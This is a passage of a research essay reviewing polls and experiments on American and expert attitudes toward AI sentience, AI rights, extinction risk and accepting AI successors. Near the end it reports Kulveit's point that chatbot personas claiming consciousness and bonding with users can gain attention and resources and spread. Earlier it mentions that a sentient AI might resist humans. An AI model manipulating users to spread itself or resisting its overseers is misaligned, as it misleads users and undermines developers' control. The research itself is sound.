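These figures leave out people who had no opinion. The supplement came only weeks after the main 2023 survey, but it surrounded the question with others about AI safety, while the main survey concentrated on morality. That probably explains much of the seven-point difference between them, so it would be a mistake to read the figures as a steady rise followed by a dip. Without the supplement, support rose from 58% to 66% in three years, which is more than chance would be likely to produce. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave in 2025 but gives no results from it.

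Most attitudes toward AI changed little after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 measures from 2021 and 2023 and found significant changes in only nine. In 2023, people felt more threatened by AI, but they also saw more of a mind in existing systems, particularly an ability to think analytically, and had more moral concern for animal-like companion robots.

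Believing that AI can feel gives people reason to be both more concerned for it and more afraid of it. A sentient AI might have its own wishes and resist us. It might also suffer, perhaps in enormous numbers of copies, and the surest way to prevent that is never to create it. People can therefore oppose creating sentient AI out of concern for it, just as they can oppose breeding dogs with painful deformities because they care about dogs.

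The main AIMS survey counts support for bans as a form of moral consideration, among policies that might benefit sentient AIs, while the supplement counts much the same answers as caution about AI development. Someone who agrees could have either in mind, so we can infer little from the 66% about whether Americans want to protect AI systems or protect themselves from them.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 256 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary AI office assistant. In one version Corion felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came through the room, and in the other it felt nothing. Participants who read about the sentient Corion were more likely to think that fairness applies to AI (*d* = 0.26), but they also thought AI more harmful (*d* = 0.32) and gave more support to bans on advanced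 AI (*d* = 0.30).

All three effects are small, and the last two were inconsistent across the team's four experiments. One of the bans was on AI-enhanced humans, which would not spare any AI from suffering, so wariness may explain some of the increase. Describing Corion as able to choose its own goals raised perceived threat more than describing it as sentient did, but sentience had more effect on moral concern. AI successors who ran a civilization would presumably have both qualities, so people might well both sympathise with them and fear them.

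*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports that in the AIMS supplement, people who saw AI as more threatening, or were more cautious about developing it, tended to have less concern for how we treat it. This is compatible with the experiment, although it looks like the opposite pattern. Suppose one person rates their concern for AI at 6 out of 7 and their support for bans at 2, while another gives ratings of 2 and 6. If both learn about a sentient AI and raise every rating by half a point, concern and support for bans rise together, but the person with more concern still supports bans less.

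### AI researchers and the public

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 Americans the same questions about AI and subjective experience, which they defined as the ability to perceive and feel things from one's own point of view. An attention check reduced the American sample to 825. The AI researchers had all published in leading AI conferences or journals. Only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part, but the invitation didn't reveal the topic, so they can't have joined because of strong views about machine consciousness.

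| Question | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 (median) | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that it will by 2034 (median) | 30% | 25% |
| Chance that it will by 2100 (median) | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that it never will (median) | 25% | 10% |
| Agree that developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 17% |
| Agree that governments should regulate it now | 66% | 41% |
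| Agree that developers should start on safeguards now | 85% | 68% |
| Agree that such AI is more dangerous to humanity | 59% | 46% |

The researchers were less likely than the public to think that AI will never have experiences, but the two groups did not differ significantly in when they expected AI to have them. They disagree mainly about what to do. For example, 59% of the researchers disagreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with experiences, compared with 31% of the public.

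The gap on safeguards is 17 percentage points, but a majority of each group agreed. The survey statement didn't specify what the risks were or who faced them. Some people may have wanted to protect AI systems from abuse, and others to protect humans from AI systems. So agreeing with the statement, like supporting the bans in AIMS, doesn't imply that people think AI has moral standing.

Only 31% of the public agreed with a government ban and 41% disagreed, compared with 66% support in AIMS. Part of the gap is due to the sample, since these participants came from Prolific and support in the Prolific version of AIMS was 57%. AIMS also leaves out people with no opinion, and doing the same here raises support to 43%. The remaining 14 points may come from the wording, because "sentient AI", unlike "subjective experience", probably reminds people of films in which machines rebel.

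The public is also more likely than the researchers to think that some abilities require subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI would need it to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that most researchers thought required it. So ordinary people who saw an AI civilization with judges and novelists might conclude that the AIs had subjective experience, while many AI researchers would consider that an open question.

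The typical member of the public would give an AI at least some moral consideration once they were 67% confident that it had experiences, and the typical researcher would at 65%. That is a fairly low bar, but people would presumably set a much higher one for giving up the planet to AI systems.

### Doubt, partiality or a preference for living things

If people resist AI because they doubt it can have experiences, convincing them that it can should reduce their resistance. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in their fourth study. Each participant watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't, then wrote about why the arguments were probably true. The average belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds was 6.36 out of 10 after the first video and 3.02 after the second. People who watched the first video were more comfortable with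 robot staff in shops and restaurants, and more interested in having a robot as a companion (3.50 versus 1.87).

They felt this way even though they also thought that robots did more to blur the line between humans and machines. So doubt about AI minds causes some of the resistance. However, asking people to write in favour of the video may have pushed them to give consistent answers afterwards, and 3.50 out of 10 still shows little enthusiasm. Being happy to buy shampoo from a robot is also very different from accepting that robots should replace humanity.

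If people favor humans over AIs, some resistance to giving an AI moral standing should remain even when they accept that it has experiences. Dreksler and colleagues asked participants how they would treat an AI if they were confident it had subjective experience. Strong majorities in both groups wanted it to have responsibilities, such as honesty and accountability. More people agreed than disagreed that it should get respect and legal protection. But support for protecting such systems was much lower than support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

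Doubt can't explain this result if participants accepted the premise, though some may not have. Favoring humans doesn't explain it well either, because animals and forests aren't human. Perhaps people care more about living things than about machines, or think of animals as distant relatives. They may also see animals as vulnerable and AI as powerful, and feel that powerful beings need less protection.

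In the AIMS supplement, Americans strongly favoured bans on AI-enhanced humans and generally opposed uploading. Few people can doubt that a person with an AI implant has experiences, so opposition to enhancement must have some other cause. People may be partial to humans as they are now, but a fear that the rich would enhance themselves and dominate everyone else would produce the same answers.

The evidence suggests that public resistance to AI successors would come from both doubt that AIs are conscious and partiality toward humans. The doubt is better established, because people attribute so little consciousness to humanlike robots and because changing their beliefs about robot minds changes how they feel about robots. The evidence for partiality is more indirect, and some of it could equally be explained by a general preference for living things.

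Researchers could separate the three attitudes by asking participants to imagine that humans die out peacefully and are replaced by either conscious AI systems or intelligent animals, like the llamas in Panickssery's story. People who are partial to humans should object to both, while people who prefer living things or doubt that AI can feel should object only to the AI systems. To distinguish the last two attitudes, the researchers could tell half the participants that experts agree the AI systems are conscious. If that made people more willing to accept AI successors, doubt was part of the reason for their objection. If people became convinced that the AI systems were conscious and still preferred the llamas, it would be hard to explain their preference by either doubt or loyalty to our own species.

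## How stable these attitudes are

Current surveys are a better guide to later opinion if attitudes are stable, meaning that people give the same answer when the question is reworded, after reflecting or hearing a counter-argument, and after time has passed.

An attitude can be stable by one of these tests but not by another. For example, someone who has never thought about extinction might give pollsters the same answer every year, but change it after thinking about the question for ten minutes.

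### Which tests researchers have run

| Does the answer change... | How bad extinction is | Whether replacement by AI is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| with the wording? | Yes, a reminder of the long-term future or a description of utopia makes many more people find extinction uniquely bad | No study |
| after reflection? | Indirect evidence only | No study |
| after a counter-argument? | No study | No study |
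| over time? | Americans gave similar answers in 2022 and 2024, but different people took the two surveys | No study |

Nobody appears to have run any of the four tests on attitudes to replacement, which is unsurprising, since no representative survey seems to have included a question about it. For extinction, the biggest gap is in research on argument. Coleman and colleagues failed twice to change the priority people give to prevention, but nobody seems to have tested whether arguments change how bad people think extinction would be. The existing studies of argument measure how much people care about harm to digital minds and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

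### Four exchanges with a chatbot

One experiment tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to care about digital minds. The researchers recruited 400 Americans from Prolific, chosen to match the country in age, gender and politics. Participants read about "digital humans", computer simulations that copy a person's body and brain in exact detail. They read that digital humans would have the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans.

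Participants then rated digital humans and chimpanzees from 0 to 100 on how capable they are of suffering and how bad it would be to harm one, where 100 meant the same as for a typical human. Next, each participant had four exchanges with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For half of the participants, the researchers had told it to argue that harming a digital human is as bad as harming a typical human, and for the other half, to argue the same about harming a chimpanzee. Afterwards, participants saw their original answers and could change them.

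| Average rating by those who discussed each being | Before | After | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of harming a digital human | 44.4 | 56.9 | 0.59 |
| A digital human's capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 | 0.48 |
| Badness of harming a chimpanzee | 83.9 | 87.6 | 0.36 |
| A chimpanzee's capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 0.21 |

A shift of 12.5 points is large for such a short conversation, but it doesn't show that views about digital humans are less settled than views about animals. The chimpanzee ratings had much less room to rise. As a share of the distance to 100, the two harm ratings rose by almost the same amount, 22% for digital humans and 23% for chimpanzees.

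Some participants may have changed their answers only to be obliging, since they had heard a chatbot argue for one side and the survey then invited them to revise. The researchers compared each change with the change among people who had discussed the other being, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because those people had no reason to think anyone wanted them to revise that rating. The team planned to question everyone again about a month later to see whether the effect lasted, but no results from that follow-up appear to have been published.

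The experiment also suggests why people care so little about digital humans. Participants rated their capacity to suffer at only 54 on average, although the text had just said it was the same as ours, so many evidently didn't believe the text. People who doubted that digital humans could suffer also saw less wrong in harming them. Across both beings, each extra point for capacity to suffer went with 0.65 more points for how wrong it is to harm them, compared with 0.12 for each extra point for intelligence.

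The researchers conclude that low concern for digital beings comes mainly from doubt about their sentience, not from prejudice against them as such. They also estimate that changed beliefs about suffering account for 0.60 points of the rise in moral concern for digital humans and 5.92 points of the rise for chimpanzees. These figures look swapped, since 5.92 is more than the whole rise for chimpanzees. If 5.92 belongs to digital humans, these changed beliefs account for just under half of the 12.5-point rise in concern for them.

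So doubt about sentience probably explains a lot, but not everything. Before the conversation, participants rated harm to digital humans 9 points below their capacity to suffer, compared with 3 points for chimpanzees. This could be a mild bias against digital beings, and a national survey gives a stronger hint of one. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans whether AI systems should have any legal rights or protections *if* they become conscious. Only 14% said yes, 55% said no and 30% weren't sure. Some of the 55% may have been unable to take the condition seriously, and others may think that a conscious being deserves kindness but not rights. But doubt about sentience can't explain a "no" from anyone who accepted the condition.

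Those answers are not very stable either. Excluding people who were unsure, 20% supported rights. In the 2023 AIMS survey, which also excludes people with no opinion, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

Even a lasting increase in concern for digital humans wouldn't show that people had become more willing to be replaced by them. Most people think it is wrong to harm their neighbours' children but don't want those children to replace their own.

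### A public lecture and a packet of articles

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counter-arguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

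The 89 people who answered both surveys chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. People also became more confident in their answers.

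Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Before the event, people's estimates didn't depend significantly on how much they knew about the subject. Afterwards, those who had known less gave higher estimates than those who had known more. This doesn't fit the explanation that the newcomers were catching up with experts who already knew the arguments, because their estimates should then have moved towards those of better-informed people. Perhaps a vivid talk has an effect that wears off, and the experts had experienced this years earlier.

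These groups are too small to settle the matter. Participants reported their prior knowledge only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds may have felt that they had known very little. The study had no comparison group and no follow-up survey, and everyone who took part had chosen to attend an evening event about the book. It shows that arguments can change how likely some interested people think a catastrophe is, but it did not measure how bad they think one would be.

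Changing the words without changing the content seems to have much less effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the common worry that people misjudge AI because writers describe it as if it were human. The 815 participants, all Americans recruited through Prolific, answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Most read about either chatbots or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. For instance, one version mentioned "how they think and make the decisions they do" where the other referred to the mechanisms behind the models.

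Describing AI in humanlike language made little or no difference to people's attitudes. The combined data favoured the hypothesis of no effect for 12 of the 13 attitudes measured, including fear of losing control to AI, and were inconclusive for the other. These results don't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading about machines that "think".

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. It is less clear whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI. The researchers asked different questions about control and safety testing before and after the reading, so part of any change on those two topics may come from the difference in questions.

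Hou and colleagues suggest that people may be more sensitive to a text's substance than to its language. If that holds for extinction, people changed their answers because of the content of the reminder and the utopia in Parfit's question, which is a more respectable reason than the wording. But Hou and colleagues didn't ask about extinction, and "replacement" in their questions meant the replacement of doctors, teachers and other workers.

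### Has fear of AI grown?

Fear that AI will end humanity seems at first sight to have soared. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about it, and in September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll put concern at 73%. But the two polls asked different questions, and so did most of those in between:

| Date | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
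| May 2023 | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% |
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The May 2023 figure comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*, and the August one from a YouGov poll reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023). The August result gives reason to doubt the apparent rise, because three-quarters of each party already said yes in 2023 when asked whether AI *could* someday pose a threat. It is much easier to agree that something could threaten us than to worry that it will kill us all.

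Results vary just as much between polls about likelihood. In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Seven months later, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction likely. The first poll included non-voters, which could explain a little of the gap, and "destroy humanity" may suggest something milder than extinction. It is hard to believe that half of the worried people changed their minds in seven months.

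Repeating the same question is the best way to measure change, but Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI is rare. YouGov has repeated its 2023 question several times. MarketingProfs reports the late 2024 result, and YouGov (2025) reports the next two.

| Date | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race |
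|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points and then came back. It fell while AI was improving quickly, so people can't simply have been reacting to what the technology could do. News coverage is a more likely explanation, since the first poll came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Worries about AI in general followed a similar course. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

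Concern may have risen again since the spring. In early September 2026, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Days later, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked a similar result to warnings from industry figures. If the pattern of 2023 repeats, some of this fear will fade. Quinnipiac also polled people just after warnings about rogue AI agents, but the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives had hardly changed since March.

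Overall concern can stay steady while opinion shifts within groups. YouGov found that concern has risen sharply among liberals since 2023 but hardly changed among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. Liberals may have learned something that conservatives haven't, or they may trust AI companies and the current government less. People may also be starting to take their view of AI from their political side, as they do on many other subjects.

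All of these polls measure how much danger people expect. None included a question about how bad the end of humanity would be, or whether AI successors would make it less bad, so they can't be used to tell whether or how much attitudes on those questions have changed since 2023.

### Why successionism might spread

People might also come to accept replacement without hearing a good argument for it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit traces the appeal of successionism to the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

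Successionism relieves several worries for people who build AI. They want to think of themselves as good, but many of them know the arguments that their work could end in catastrophe. They are also sad about becoming obsolete and dread extinction. They don't want to be on the losing side of history, and they grew up believing that technology makes life better. If AI systems are our worthy heirs and their rise is inevitable, then the people building them are heroes and there is nothing to mourn.

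Kulveit thinks people assemble the ideology from ideas already in circulation, such as disgust at human cruelty, concern for the rights of AI, and grand theories of where history is going. He expects it to appeal most to people who work closest to advanced AI, and to become more appealing as advanced AI gets nearer.

One reader of the essay thought that many enthusiasts never feel the discomfort, because they assume from the start that progress is good. Another pointed out that most beliefs about AI can comfort someone. For example, people who expect near-certain doom need not fear that their own failures will decide the outcome. If successionism, optimism and despair all bring relief, the theory needs to explain why a person adopts one rather than another. Kulveit mentions that AI developers can also find relief by deciding that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people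 to build AI first, which seems to require much less of them than welcoming the end of humanity.

Another objection is that some people reach successionism by reasoning about consciousness and value. Kulveit replied that these subjects are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any position, and that almost no philosophers endorse the versions of successionism the essay describes. The first point is fair, but it also applies to opponents of successionism. As for the second, the philosopher Shiller argues for replacement at length and takes objections seriously.

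The theory would be more convincing if someone tested it. It predicts that among people who take AI risk seriously, those who build AI will be more drawn to successionism than those who don't, and that their interest will fade if they leave the industry. To test this, researchers would have to follow people as they join and leave AI companies, because a single survey couldn't rule out that successionists are keener to work in AI.

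Most members of the public don't build AI, so they lack the strongest motive, the wish not to be the villain. They also have simpler ways to cope. They can oppose AI, which is easy if their living doesn't depend on it, or they can put the matter out of their minds, as many seem to do. In the poll Jain describes, 25% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but didn't name AI as one of their top two issues. Only 6% of all voters named it. Similarly, SmarterArticles notes that 85% of chatbot users in the Yahoo/YouGov poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, though most of the sample expected AI to destroy humanity.

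That could change if AI took over much more of the work that people are proud of. Many more people outside the technology industry would then feel sad about becoming obsolete and think that resistance is hopeless. More people would also earn their living from AI and have a reason to think well of it.

Chatbots themselves could also change public attitudes. Kulveit points out that chatbot personas that claim to be conscious and form bonds with users can gain attention and resources, which helps those personas spread. Developers often have reason to prevent this, since they want assistants that seem harmless and may instruct them to deny being conscious. In the GPT-4o experiment, a chatbot raised people's concern for digital minds in four exchanges, which makes this kind of influence more plausible. However, the chatbot had been instructed to do so, and caring about digital humans is very different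 from wanting them to replace humanity.

### No settled view, or a view that information reveals?

When people's answers change easily, they may have no settled view and be making one up from whatever the pollster's question brings to mind. Or they may have a settled view about what matters, but need information or time to see what it implies for an unfamiliar case.

Some of the polling fits the idea that people make up their answers. In its second April 2023 poll, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were concerned. Later in the same survey, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. At least 23% of respondents were therefore worried about one way for humanity to end after saying that they weren't worried about its ending. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence,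 as Android Central (2025) reports, while 63% thought it likely to become too advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have said both. (The two could both be true, since a system doesn't need to be cleverer than us to be out of control, but it is doubtful that so many people had that in mind.)

Other results suggest that people already have views on these questions before they are asked. YouGov's two polls in April 2023 introduced the question about AI quite differently. One had just mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and the other had let people say that an AI catastrophe was impossible. In both, 46% were concerned. Rewriting articles in humanlike language also changed opinions very little, whereas frightening content changed some. If people were inventing their answers on the spot, those answers should be easier to change.

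The two explanations may each be right about different attitudes. Nearly everyone firmly believes that killing billions of people would be terrible, but far fewer have considered whether it matters if no people come after us, or whether a machine could count as a person. People may therefore have settled views about AI replacing humanity through murder or coercion, but none about humanity ending peacefully and leaving conscious successors.

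Several kinds of evidence would help to tell the explanations apart:

- **Repeating the question to the same people.** Suppose 45% of a sample are concerned this month and 45% next month. If everyone answered at random in those proportions, about half would still give the same answer twice (0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505). If people have settled views, nearly all of them should. YouGov's published totals can't distinguish the two cases.
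- **Arguing both sides, in random order.** In the chatbot experiment, the model argued only for moral concern. Researchers could have it argue for and against, with half the participants hearing each side first. People with no settled view would tend to agree with whatever they heard last. People who were working out what they already believed should end up in much the same place either way.
- **Predicting who will change.** Researchers could first ask participants what they value, then tell them that AI successors would be conscious and happy. Someone who values future happiness should become more willing to accept replacement, and someone who is partial to humans should not. If both changed equally, their stated values would not be doing much of the work.
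- **Waiting.** A change that is still there a month later, when nobody reminds participants of the argument or shows them their earlier answers, is more likely to be a considered view than one that disappears by the weekend.
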